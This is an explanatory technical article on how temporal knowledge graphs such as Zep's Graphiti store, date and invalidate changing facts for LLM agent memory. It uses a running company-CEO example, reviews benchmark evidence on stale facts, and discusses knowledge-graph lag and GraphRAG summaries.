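The software closes Ruiz's fact by using Osei's start date as its end date. This works when one person hands over directly to the next. If Ruiz had left on 1 February and the post had stayed vacant for a month, the graph would still show her in office until 1 March, unless a message gave her real leaving date.

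Graphiti has one record for Ruiz where the bi-temporal table had two rows. A query for what the store would have returned on 2 March has to ignore her end date, because `expired_at` shows that the software added it two days later. Other changes are harder to reconstruct. In Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs*, for example, a man says he bought a phone in July and then corrects the month to August. The software replaces the July date in the graph, so it survives only in his original message.

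### What has changed since the paper

Zep's current documentation page, *How Graph Creation Works*, lists much the same steps, except that the software now dates facts before matching entities. Several changes since January 2025 leave less to the model's judgement. According to Zep's *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0*, the software first looks for an identical name and then for one with nearly the same spelling. It calls a model only if both checks fail or the name is too short to compare reliably. "Ben Osei" and "Benjamin Osei" share fewer than half of their three-letter pieces, far below the 90% needed for an automatic match, so a model would decide whether they are the same person.

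In version 0.29.0, from April 2026, Zep began dating facts in a separate step and added an option to extract entities and facts in a single model call. Zep's *Deterministic entity dedupe and strict ontology extraction* describes a July change that lets developers specify a property that identifies an entity, such as a company's web domain. Two records with the same domain then merge even if the company's name is "Norvik" in one and "Norvik plc" in the other.

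### How each step can fail

Suppose the graph already contains a different Ben Osei, an auditor at one of Norvik's suppliers. The software checks for identical names first, so it may well merge the two men into one entity. A search for links between Norvik and its suppliers would then find a conflict of interest that doesn't exist. Zep generally leaves duplicates when identity is unclear, because a wrong merge is hard to undo, but it may not treat two identical names as an unclear case. An employee number wouldn't necessarily separate them either, because the software compares names when the identifying values don't match.

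A graph can store a correct fact with the wrong date. *Graph-based Agent Memory* points out that phrases like "last Friday" are often ambiguous. In Zep's *Facts*, "one week ago" becomes the date exactly seven days before the message. If the colleague had written "last week" on 4 March, the same rule would date the start of Osei's term to 25 February, four days early. Zep's *Prepare Data for Ingestion* warns that a message without a date gets the date it was loaded. If the colleague's message had no date and was loaded on 20 March, "last week" would become 13 March, and the graph would show Ruiz in office for 12 days too long.

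Statements in the present tense cause a related problem, because the software uses the date of the text as the fact's start date. In an example from Graphiti's documentation, an article dated 1 January 2023 says "Alice is the CEO of Acme Corp." The graph records that day as the start of her term, with the comment "when Alice became CEO", although the article doesn't give a start date. If last autumn's magazine profile were the graph's only source on Ruiz, the graph would list nobody as running Norvik in 2024.

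A model may also mistake a temporary arrangement for a permanent replacement. Suppose that in 2024 the finance director, Lena Park, was acting chief executive while Ruiz was on leave. A model could treat Park's role as a contradiction and close Ruiz's fact, and there might never be a news report of Ruiz's return to correct the error. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a new state that replaces an old one, a correction of an error, and two states that are both valid in different contexts. It warns against applying a "newest-wins rule" to all three.

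The opposite error is to miss a real contradiction. Graphiti's check for duplicates compares only facts that join the same two entities, so it never compares the fact about Norvik and Osei with the one about Norvik and Ruiz. The search for contradictions has to be wider. In a copy of the code published by Glama, a directory of MCP servers, one query finds facts that share at least one entity with the new fact and have similar wording. Ruiz's fact qualifies because both facts are about Norvik. But if the company appears as "Norvik Group" in the report and the software creates a second entity for it, this query won't find Ruiz's fact, which will stay open unless a broader text search finds it. Zep argues that duplicate entities often do little harm because a search tends to find both. That argument is fair for answering questions but weaker for closing old facts.

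The same input may not give the same result twice. The documentation for Cognee, a rival memory system, includes a demonstration with a warning that the number of contradictions flagged varies from run to run.

Finally, an old report may be loaded late, as when somebody adds the autumn profile of Ruiz on 10 March. Rasmussen and colleagues write that Graphiti prioritises newly received information, which could make the graph show Ruiz as chief executive again. *Beyond Static Graphs* describes a safer rule, in which the software sorts two conflicting facts by when they began in the world and closes the earlier one. Under that rule, a profile dated autumn 2025 can't displace Osei. But if the profile was loaded without its date, Ruiz's fact starts on 10 March, nine days after Osei's, and the software closes Osei's. The graph then gives the wrong chief executive, even though its dates look complete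 and consistent. Zep lists dates that "silently default to ingestion time" among the problems its customers constantly run into.

### How accurately models extract entities

Release notes for version 0.29.1, from May 2026, include one measurement of Graphiti's extraction. On 500 examples from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, Zep reports an F1 score of 0.674 for entities. F1 combines precision P, the share of extracted entities that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct entities that the model extracted:

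F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the extracted entities would be wrong and about a third of the correct ones would be missing. Some of those errors are probably harmless, since people can disagree about what counts as an entity, and Zep's list of unwanted entities includes clock times and slogans. The score also doesn't cover dating a fact or marking the one it replaces as no longer current, which are the steps that matter most for stale facts.

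Errors compound, as they do in a long run of tool calls. If extraction, matching, dating and comparison were each right 95% of the time, independently, only 81% of messages would be processed without an error.

### Searching the graph

Graphiti searches the graph in three ways. Two work like a document search, one by comparing meanings and the other by matching words. The third follows links from the entities or facts already found to collect their neighbours. Daniel Chalef, Zep's founder, says in *Graphiti* that none of this needs a model call and that 95% of searches finish within 300 milliseconds.

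The software then places the best results in the context window as text with dates:

```
Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Norvik (2021-03-01 - 2026-03-01)
Ben Osei is chief executive of Norvik (2026-03-01 - present)
```

Explicit end dates like Ruiz's let the larger models answer almost perfectly in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. The word "present" is less reliable, because it appears whenever the graph has no end date.

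*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves facts. Graphiti's documentation now describes a filter for facts that held on a given day, but a developer or a model still has to turn a question like "Who ran Norvik in January?" into a date. Ranking can also favour old facts. One of Zep's optional methods ranks facts by how often a conversation mentions them, which would favour Ruiz for a while after she left, much as repetition in training text does.

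### Writing a formal query

Instead of searching, a model can write a query in a formal language such as Cypher or SPARQL. In Cypher, the question about January might look like this:

```
MATCH (c:Company {name: "Norvik"})-[r:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE]->(p:Person)
WHERE r.valid_at <= date("2026-01-15")
  AND (r.invalid_at IS NULL OR r.invalid_at > date("2026-01-15"))
RETURN p.name
```

It returns Ruiz. Without the two lines about dates, it would also return Osei. A formal query is also better for questions that need a complete list, such as which of Norvik's 40 suppliers have changed their chief executive this year. A search that returns the 20 most relevant facts, as in Rasmussen and colleagues' experiments, can't cover 40 companies.

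However, the model has to use the graph's exact vocabulary. By default, Zep generates a name for each relation it extracts, so it may label one appointment `CHIEF_EXECUTIVE` and another `LEADS`. A query for `CHIEF_EXECUTIVE` will miss the appointment labeled `LEADS`, and the model may conclude that the company has no chief executive. Developers can reduce this problem by defining the relation types in advance.

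### A graph layer over insurance tables

The best-known evidence that a graph helps models write queries comes from *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance company's data. In one condition, GPT-4 saw the definitions of 13 database tables and wrote each query in SQL. In the other, it saw a description of the business as a graph of claims, policies and payments, and wrote each query in SPARQL. A query counted as correct if it returned the right data.

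| Questions | SQL on tables | SPARQL on graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simple report, up to 4 tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, up to 4 tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple report, more than 4 tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, more than 4 tables | 0% | 38.7% |
| All questions | 16.7% | 54.2% |

The data stayed in ordinary database tables, and software translated each SPARQL query into SQL. The graph was a layer of description over those tables. GPT-4 therefore had an explanation of the business concepts and how they related, which the bare table definitions lacked. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this explanation from that of the graph's form. Adding the same explanation to the SQL prompt would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers worked for data.world, whose software provided the graph layer.

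GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably do much better with bare tables. Until the test is repeated on those models, the 37.5-point gap should be treated as a result about GPT-4 in 2023. The test also did not involve changing facts. If the table under the graph layer still names Ruiz, even a perfect SPARQL query will return Ruiz.

### Leaving the conflict until somebody asks

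When the news arrives, Graphiti determines that Osei has replaced Ruiz. *APEX-MEM* (Banerjee, Moshtaghi and colleagues, 2026) postpones that step. It stores conversations as dated events in a property graph and only adds to the graph. When a user asks a question, an agent with several search tools gathers the relevant events, works out which ones conflict or have changed, and writes a short summary for the model that answers.

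For Norvik, the store would contain both the autumn profile and the 4 March report. Neither would alter the other, so loading the profile late could not close Osei's record. If the agent wrongly picked Ruiz for one briefing, the stored events would not change, and a better model could use them to reach the right answer next month.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to settle the conflict every time and may do so inconsistently. It also has to find both sides of the conflict. If a search returns five events about Ruiz but misses the report about Osei, nothing in those five events shows that they are out of date. Models often failed at a similar task in TREK.

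*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes Engram, which stores each message at once and later distils it into a bi-temporal graph. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) describes a method that keeps every fact and replaces the model's judgement at each write with a learned formula. The formula is meant to make newer facts take precedence over older ones when the facts can change, such as who runs a company, but not when they are fixed, such as a person's birthplace.

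### When a model's mistake becomes evidence

Suppose on 10 March a model relies on the old profile and writes in a briefing, "Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Norvik." If the system saves the briefing as an episode, the extraction step turns that sentence into a fact that starts on 10 March. Osei's fact started earlier, so the software may close it. The next time the user asks, the search returns Ruiz with the dates "10 March 2026 - present" and a source, which is the model's own mistaken briefing. If the model repeats the error in two more briefings, the graph will appear to have three sources for Ruiz being chief executive.

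Systems do store such output. Zep's *Memory security best practices* lists model-generated summaries among the things a search may return, and tells developers to treat all results as untrusted evidence. In a more obvious case, a Zep customer found up to nine kilobytes of a model's reasoning in fields meant for details such as phone numbers. Zep now instructs models not to do this and, by default, drops most text values longer than 250 characters, though a short value such as the name "Ana Ruiz" would still pass.

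According to the write-up of a talk by Chalef (2026), *Citation Needed*, deleting an episode that closed a fact doesn't reopen the fact. If an engineer deleted the faulty briefing of 10 March, the new fact about Ruiz would disappear, but Osei's would stay closed, leaving the graph with no current chief executive for Norvik. Since June 2026, users have been able to fix this by manually clearing the end date on Osei's fact, as Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes* explains.

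### Checks before writing

As a precaution, Zep suggests loading trusted facts first, starting with an employee directory, so that later messages have correct entities to match. Messages then can't overwrite an existing identifying value such as an employee number, but this protection doesn't cover the fact that Osei runs Norvik.

Developers can also hold back doubtful material for review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises them to validate what enters an agent's memory and to review a queue of quarantined inputs. One criticism from Commonplace, a competing approach to memory, is that Graphiti creates and closes facts without such a queue. Developers can add part of this themselves with Zep, which lets them label a document as approved, copies the label to the facts extracted from it, and can limit a search to approved material. Labels on ordinary chat messages don't carry over to the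 extracted facts, though, and a model's own statements are most likely to enter through those messages.

For Norvik, the most useful rule may be that text written by a model can never close a fact. A program could also check that every company has exactly one current chief executive, with exceptions for those that have two. This check would catch a missed contradiction, which leaves two names, and the deletion of the briefing, which leaves none. It would not catch the briefing of 10 March while it was still in the graph, because Norvik would have one chief executive, Ana Ruiz.

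## Test results on facts that have changed

A graph with some wrong entries could still lead to correct answers more often than a folder of documents or an edited model. Three studies test this on facts that have changed. In each, a system with a graph has the best headline score, but none of the studies shows that the graph was the reason.

### Editing, search and an event graph

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared model editing, further training and retrieval on the same new facts. They had a language model extract 513 facts from Wikipedia about events between January 2024 and October 2025, such as changes of chief executive, player transfers and product releases. Each fact is a triple with one date, so Osei's appointment would be (Norvik, chief executive, Ben Osei, 1 March 2026). They tested three models that are now old, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, because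 their training data ended in 2023, before any of these events.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Older history | 111 | Who was the world's richest person in March 2014? |
| One new fact | 513 | Who was the richest on 20 August 2025? |
| One subject over time | 218 | Who held that position during 2024? |
| Several sources | 59 | Which company's rising share price cost Elon Musk first place? |
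| General knowledge | 817 | Which star is the brightest in the night sky? |

The general questions, from an existing test called TruthfulQA, check whether an update damages unrelated knowledge. These are the main results, in per cent:

| Model and method | Older history | One new fact | One subject over time | Several sources | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no update | 45.9 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 | 21.2 |
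| Llama 3.1, ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.1, plain RAG | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 45.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1, Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o, no update | 61.3 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 67.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o, iterative RAG | 7.2 | 93.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 69.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o, Chronos | 64.0 | 96.3 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

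ROME, which edits one fact at a time, made Llama worse than it was with no update. With LoRA training, Llama learned many of the individual facts, but it could seldom combine them, and it lost some of its knowledge of older history. When asked who was the world's richest person on five dates in 2024, the model edited with WISE, a newer method, answered "Elon Musk" every time and was right twice.

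Chronos, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, leaves the weights alone. The model first picks out the people and things named in the question and the period it asks about. Software then searches the store once for each name and ranks the facts by

score = 0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × exp(−days outside the period ÷ 180)

Next, the model adds relevant facts from its training, and either supplies a missing link or triggers another search. Finally, the software links the facts in date order and also links those that share a person or thing. Liu and colleagues call the result an Event Evolution Graph. The model receives it as text, written as a timeline for the period and a history of each name.

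The formula has a weakness that a validity interval would avoid. For a question about who ran Norvik in January 2026, Osei's record gets 85% of the credit for date because it is only 29 days outside the period. Ruiz is the right answer, but her record dates from March 2021 and gets almost none. The model can still answer correctly if the search returns both records, but the ranking doesn't help.

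### Where Chronos gets its lead

With GPT-4o, Chronos averaged 19.3 points more than iterative RAG, which could search up to three times. That average weights each kind of question equally, so 59 questions about several sources count as much as 513 about single facts. More than half of the lead, 11.4 points, comes from older history.

The RAG systems could answer almost none of the questions about older history, because the new facts all dated from 2024 or later and the RAG prompt restricted the model to search results. GPT-4o without search got 61.3% of these questions right. Chronos used the same model and added its recalled knowledge to the evidence. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, accuracy on older history fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, while accuracy on all three kinds of question about new facts rose slightly. Chronos's accuracy on older history therefore came from the model's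 weights, and a RAG system allowed to use the model's memory might well have matched it.

Chronos beat iterative RAG by 3 points on questions about single new facts, such as who runs Norvik (15 more correct answers out of 513). On questions that join several sources, it led by 25 points (15 more out of 59). The second lead is too large to dismiss, but the graph was not the only difference between the two systems.

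Chronos usually had more facts. Each search returned up to four facts, and Chronos ran one search per name. In a worked example about Musk losing first place when Oracle's share price jumped, three searches returned eight facts, twice as many as plain RAG could receive. Chronos also let the model reason step by step before answering, while the instructions for both kinds of RAG did not allow this. GPT-4o doesn't reason privately before it replies, so writing out the steps could matter a lot on a question with several parts.

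The model's memory helped here too. The Oracle example depends on Larry Ellison having co-founded the company in 1977, a fact that cannot have come from a store of events since 2024. Chronos got 42 of the 59 multi-source questions right, and 31 without the step that fills such gaps or searches again.

The best evidence for the graph comes from Liu and colleagues' tests with one of the two lists left out. Without the history of each name, accuracy on several sources fell from 71.2% to 50.9%, and without the timeline it fell to 55.9%. But leaving out a list can remove facts as well as change their arrangement. The timeline covers only the period in the question, so without the histories the model would no longer be given the fact that Ellison co-founded Oracle. The lists also don't require a graph, since sorting the rows of an ordinary table once by date and once by name could produce both.

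Plain RAG very probably searched the same clean, dated facts as the other retrieval systems, though Liu and colleagues never say so outright. All these systems used the same search program and the same number of results per search, and the RAG instructions refer to retrieved facts rather than articles. If they did share a store, the comparison is fairer to RAG than most, but it is also easier than real use for every system. Liu and colleagues wrote the single-fact questions from the stored facts, so each answer was already there with its date. In TREK, where models had to make their own records from conflicting web pages, structured evidence helped little or not at all.

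### Four more answers for Zep

A system that builds its graph from conversations has a harder job because it must first extract the facts. Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant, using a version in which conversations average 115,000 tokens. One of the six question types covers facts the user later updated, such as a job or address. The researchers compared a model given the whole conversation with the same model given the facts and entity summaries that Zep ranked most relevant.

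| Questions | GPT-4o, whole conversation | GPT-4o with Zep | GPT-4o-mini, whole conversation | GPT-4o-mini with Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated facts | 78.2% | 83.3% | 76.9% | 74.4% |
| Reasoning about dates | 45.1% | 62.4% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| What the assistant had said | 94.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| All questions | 60.2% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 63.8% |

The four percentages for updated facts all fit a group of 78 questions. If so, GPT-4o went from 61 right answers to 65, and GPT-4o-mini went from 60 to 58. The net gain is two answers in 156, which could easily be chance. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble understanding Zep's dates. That is possible, but a loss of two answers is so small that it may not need an explanation.

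The gains on reasoning about dates are much larger and appear with both models, but the graph is only one possible explanation. Zep also cut the text in the context window from 115,000 tokens to about 1,600, and models often do better with less irrelevant text. A plain search that returned the most relevant messages with their dates would also have shortened the text, but Rasmussen and colleagues didn't test one. Their experiment is good evidence that selected information works better than the full text, at least for these models, but it doesn't show whether the graph added anything beyond that selection.

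### Twelve memory systems

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, did include a plain search, comparing 12 memory systems with plain RAG and with giving the model the whole history. They again used LongMemEval questions for updated facts, and counted an answer as right if it contained the expected words. The table shows a selection. Times are averages per query and include building the memory.

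| System | How it stores information | Updated facts | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Graph with dates | 44.4% | 155.1 s |
| Cognee | Graph, with other databases | 37.8% | 116.5 s |
| MemoryOS | Segments of text in several tiers | 35.6% | 28.6 s |
| MemTree | Tree of summaries | 31.1% | 15.9 s |
| MemOS | Text with labels, in vector and graph databases | 28.9% | Not reported |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 26.7% | 17.9 s |
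| Whole history | Unprocessed text | 20.0% | Not reported |
| Plain RAG | Pieces of text | 20.0% | Not reported |
| Mem0 | Separate short facts | 15.6% | 35.9 s |

This is the strongest result for a graph on updated facts. Two of the researchers work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS, but MemOS came fifth on this measure, so their affiliation doesn't explain Zep's win.

Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of questions. Every score in the column is consistent with a total of 45 questions, which would mean 20 right answers for Zep and nine each for plain RAG and the whole history. A gap of 11 answers is probably not due to chance. Zep would be only three answers ahead of Cognee and four ahead of MemoryOS, which is too few to rank the three systems.

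MemoryOS has no graph, yet it gave seven more correct answers than plain RAG and also beat MemOS and A-MEM, which both use graphs. So a system could improve on updated facts without a graph, and having one did not guarantee the largest gain. The systems also differ in how they extract facts, search and summarise, and any of these differences could explain their ranking.

Zep's advantage didn't extend to other questions about time. It scored 13.3% on LongMemEval's date reasoning questions, close to the 12.0% for a model given the whole conversation history. On questions about dates in the LoCoMo conversations, Zep scored 4.8%, compared with 8.1% for a model given the whole history.

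A model given the whole history got 20.0% of updated facts right in this study but 77 to 78% in Zep's own test. Marking must account for part of the difference, because exact-phrase marking counts a correct answer in other words as wrong. The answering models and the preparation of the conversations may also have differed. Marking doesn't fully explain the low scores, because even when Zhou and colleagues had a language model judge the answers, Zep got 48.0% on LongMemEval as a whole, well below the 63.8% and 71.2% that its makers reported. The 44.4% is therefore useful for comparing systems within this study but a poor estimate of how often Zep would name the right chief executive.

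Time also matters in judging the result. Zep took 155 seconds per query on average, most of it presumably spent building the graph, since Zep's makers measured response times of about three seconds. A system that builds a memory once and answers thousands of questions from it would spread that building time across them. Even so, MemoryOS scored 82.0 on the study's combined measure of answer quality, while Zep and Cognee scored just over 84 and took four to five times as long.

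### Mem0 with and without a graph

Comparing one system with and without a graph is a better way to measure what the graph adds. Mem0 allows this because it normally stores short facts as text and can add a graph beside them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, its LongMemEval answers contained the expected words 9.3% of the time without the graph and 8.3% with it. On LoCoMo, exact matches fell from 3.2% to 3.0%, while a score for overlapping words rose from 6.2 to 6.5. *Memanto* notes that Mem0's makers also found only marginal gains from the graph.

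This comparison changes far less than one between Zep and plain RAG, but Mem0 did so badly in this study that the graph had little useful information to link. If the extraction step never records Osei's appointment, linking the facts it did record won't recover his name. The scores also cover all kinds of questions, not only those about updates.

Some reported scores are higher, and they don't favour graphs either. Banerjee and colleagues report 88.9% on LoCoMo and 86.2% on LongMemEval for APEX-MEM, which uses a graph. *Memanto*, which has no graph, reports 87.1% and 89.8%. *Chronos* (2026) describes a system, unrelated to the one of the same name by Liu and colleagues, that keeps a calendar of dated events next to the original messages. It scored 90.2% on LongMemEval's date questions, and its makers conclude that such agents can do without a full knowledge graph.

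Each of these figures comes from the system's own makers, who chose their own model, so the figures can't be used to rank the designs. They are also either averages over many kinds of question or results for questions that don't involve updated facts, so they are weak evidence of how well a system handles updates. LoCoMo is particularly weak here, and *Beyond Dialogue Time* criticises it for not testing updates effectively. In one LoCoMo run with GPT-4o-mini, reported in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025), giving the model the whole conversation scored 72.3%, ahead of Mem0 at 61.3%, Zep at 58.5% and plain RAG at 30.2%.

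### Changes that nobody announces

The message about Norvik states that Osei took over from Ruiz, but people often leave such changes unstated. A user who planned to meet Osei at the Harbour Street plant might later mention that Norvik has sold the plant, without adding that the meeting needs a new location. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such scenarios, with each pair of old and new remarks hidden in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the others, a change in one thing undermines another, as when a user who planned to cycle to work breaks a leg.

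Each scenario came with three questions. One asked directly whether the old information still held, one took it for granted, and one made an ordinary request that depended on it. If the old information was that a meeting would be at Harbour Street, the questions might be "Is the meeting still at Harbour Street?", "What's the best route to the Harbour Street meeting?" and "Can you plan my day with Osei?"

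Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the ordinary models, at 55.2%. When both remarks concerned the same thing, it answered 92.0% of the direct questions correctly but only 30.0% of those that assumed the old information still held. A model can evidently detect that a fact is stale and still answer as if it were true when the user assumes it is.

Zep scored 6.0% and Mem0 8.3%, slightly less than the 8.7% for plain GPT-4o-mini, the model that all the memory systems used. The plain model had an advantage because the researchers shortened its history to fit but always kept both remarks. A stronger model might also make better use of Zep's graph. The result still shows that dated links don't help if the system doesn't infer that the new remark makes the old one invalid.

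LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems at 17.8%, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct questions but still got more than half of those wrong. When a new remark arrived, LightMem frequently found the old one, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues then built CUPMem, which makes that judgement when information arrives. It files memories under fixed headings, such as health or daily routine. For each new session, a model checks the related headings and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each older memory, or to mark the current state as unknown. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, which suggests that checking memories when information arrives matters a great deal. However, the same people designed the test and the system, so the result needs independent confirmation, and CUPMem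 did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests. A graph could store the results of these checks, but so could a table with columns for heading and status.

### The missing control

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) comes closest to a fair test of graphs, which would change only the form of the store. The main test uses 468 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The software being tested receives each version of a fact as a short sentence, in order, and then has to find the current one.

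Murshed compared overwriting an outdated sentence with marking it as no longer valid, as Graphiti does. When the software could reliably tell that two sentences were about the same fact, both methods put the current version first for 97.2% of questions. Marking sentences as invalid meant storing 995 sentences instead of 467, because the old answers were kept.

The simplest store kept every sentence and used ordinary similarity search. A small Qwen model that read the top five results answered 55.8% of questions about a single fact correctly when the sentences had no dates. Adding the year to each sentence raised that to 95.9%, two points below the score with overwriting. A second model, GLM-4.6, improved from 61.1% to 95.7% with the same change.

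Murshed also ran Graphiti itself on a subset of 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked the old fact as ended in 157 of 179 updates, but its default search ignored those end dates and put the current fact first only 34.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% for plain search. Moving the facts that were still valid to the top raised this to 83.3% and improved the Qwen model's answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. Zep normally prints dates beside the facts, which would probably have helped the model even with the default search.

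StaleBench tests dates and invalidation, but not links between facts. In the main comparison, the "graph" is a list of sentences, each marked for validity, and no question requires more than one fact. The sentences follow templates and give dates only as years. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares seven text formats for the same graph facts. The longest format was among the most accurate, so accuracy did not depend on brevity. However, the facts in this experiment don't change over time.

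None of these studies stored the same dated facts as a graph, a table and plain sentences, then tested all three with the same questions. Such a test would need to return the same number of facts from each store and give the model the same freedom to reason, since Chronos differed from its rivals in both. It would also need to score different types of question separately. A graph can do little better than a dated sentence on "Who runs Norvik?" It is most likely to do better on questions that follow a chain of relationships, such as which of Norvik's suppliers has a director who worked with Osei.

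The test would also have to be larger than the subsets of LongMemEval. Suppose that on one question in ten, only one of two stores leads to the right answer. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point advantage for either store would then require about 300 questions of each kind. Zep's own test appears to have had 78 questions on updated facts, and the comparison of twelve systems 45.

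## What graphs cost and how they go out of date

When Ana Ruiz leaves Norvik, someone or something has to notice and report it before a graph, a table or a folder of documents can be updated. Changing the storage format can't remove this limit, whatever a fair test of formats might show.

### Four ways to fall behind

If none of the sources that the software reads mentions Ben Osei's appointment, the graph will show Ruiz as chief executive indefinitely. If an update arrives late, as the report of 4 March did, the graph is wrong until it arrives.

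A wrong update replaces a true fact with a false one, perhaps because a model misread a message. In a public graph, the error may also be deliberate. *WiDiff* (2026), which extracts changes from Wikidata's edit history, notes that some edits reflect changes in the world, while others are quality fixes, vandalism or disputes between editors.

The fourth problem is that some facts expire on dates nobody recorded. Suppose a supplier's safety certificate lasts two years and the graph has only the issue date. No newspaper or colleague would report the lapse, so somebody has to enter the expiry date, or a date for checking again, along with the original fact.

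A store can also receive an update but fail to link it to the fact it replaces. Murshed made StaleBench harder by shortening names in later sentences, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard". A store that matched exact names put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions with full names but only 16.9% with short ones, because it no longer matched most updates to the earlier fact. Matching similar spellings instead gave 71.4%. Keeping every sentence and using the spelling match to interpret the question gave 83.1%.

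### How far Wikidata lags

Wikidata trails Wikipedia by 69 days on average, according to *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system Apple uses to keep its knowledge graph current. The figure comes from *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023), where it applied to facts from a sample of questions to a virtual assistant. For facts that came up in complaints on social media, the lag was 85 days. Both figures are at least three years old and may not describe Wikidata today.

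A simple formula turns a delay into a rate of error:

share of time out of date ≈ changes per year × delay in years

If a post changes hands every four years, a 69-day delay would leave about 5% of entries out of date at any time (0.25 × 69 ÷ 365). The real share would be higher, because Wikipedia also lags behind events.

Khorshidi and colleagues list height, population, net worth, age and date of birth among commonly stale properties. Since a date of birth doesn't change, the list must include facts that were missing or wrong from the start. Stale ages are avoidable, because software can calculate an age from the date of birth.

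Apple's system, in use since May 2025, treats an edit to a Wikipedia page as a sign that facts about its subject may have changed. One model extracts facts from the page, a second checks that the text supports them, and other software chooses between competing values. Most updates take less than two hours, and new facts appear about 50 days earlier than under Apple's older process.

Staff check about 2,000 random triples a week, and the system stays in use only if at least 95% are correct. The system takes in 150,000 to 250,000 new facts a day, so staff check roughly one in every 500 to 900. This is enough to estimate the error rate but not to find most of the errors. The checks also can't reveal missed updates, since the sample includes only facts that arrived.

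Some parts of Wikidata can be far more out of date than the average. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of language models, checked its harder Wikidata questions against other sources. About 75% of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. For example, Wikidata still placed Roku in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019.

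That 75% is not a rate for Wikidata as a whole. The researchers graded each question's difficulty by which models answered it correctly. If Wikidata's answer was out of date, a model that gave the current answer was marked wrong, which made the question look hard. Outdated facts would therefore be concentrated in the hardest groups.

In a broader comparison, *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) took 2,870 questions with answers from Wikipedia tables and related text, and had models query a copy of Wikidata from 10 May 2025. The largest model got a usable answer from the graph for about half of the questions.

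| Comparison | Share of usable answers |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6% |
| Wikidata more precise or complete | 11.3% |
| Wikipedia more precise or complete | 9.4% |
| Both right, but at different times | 2.0% |
| Different answers | 38.7% |

The last group mixes real conflicts with badly written queries, so 38.7% overstates how often Wikidata was wrong. The 2.0% is only about 27 answers, and Wikidata wasn't always the older source. For example, Wikidata gave the date of the third season's last episode for a question about the season finale of *Designated Survivor*, while the Wikipedia answer dated from the second season.

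Missing facts were a bigger problem for Wikidata than outdated ones. It had entries for the series *Decoupled* and for its director, Hardik Mehta, but no link between them. Gaps like this can mislead a user without producing an error. If a graph lists no directors for half of Norvik's suppliers, a search for directors who once worked with Osei may return nothing, and the model may report that there are none.

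### GraphRAG and its stored summaries

GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, stores summaries as well as facts, and these can also go out of date. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads the documents and extracts entities and the relations between them.
2. Software groups entities that have many links to one another, with small groups inside larger ones.
3. A model writes a summary of each group.
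4. When a user asks a broad question, a model answers from the summaries.

This helps with a question like "What are the main risks in Norvik's supply chain?", which no single passage is likely to answer. Plain RAG could miss risks that the reports describe in different words from the question.

But one changed fact can affect several summaries. Suppose the groups have three levels, for companies, regions and the whole industry. Ruiz might appear in the summaries of Norvik, its region and the industry. If Osei came from a company in another region, the summaries of that company and region are now wrong too. Updating the graph means closing one record and adding another, but five summaries need rewriting. Until that happens, a user who asks a broad question can still get Ruiz's name, even though the graph's records correctly name Osei.

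Rebuilding everything after each change would be slow and expensive. If the software kept a list of the records behind each summary, as with the saved note about the Harbour Street plant, it could rewrite only the five summaries that the appointment affects. In a graph with 400 summaries, that avoids almost 99% of the rewriting. The groups are harder to update, because Osei's new links may move him from one group to another. A developer can redo the groups only occasionally, but in the meantime some summaries will cover the wrong people and companies.

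*LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by leaving out relations and summaries. Its graph links each entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. When a new document arrives, the software processes only that document, without calling a language model. This cut indexing time by more than 77%.

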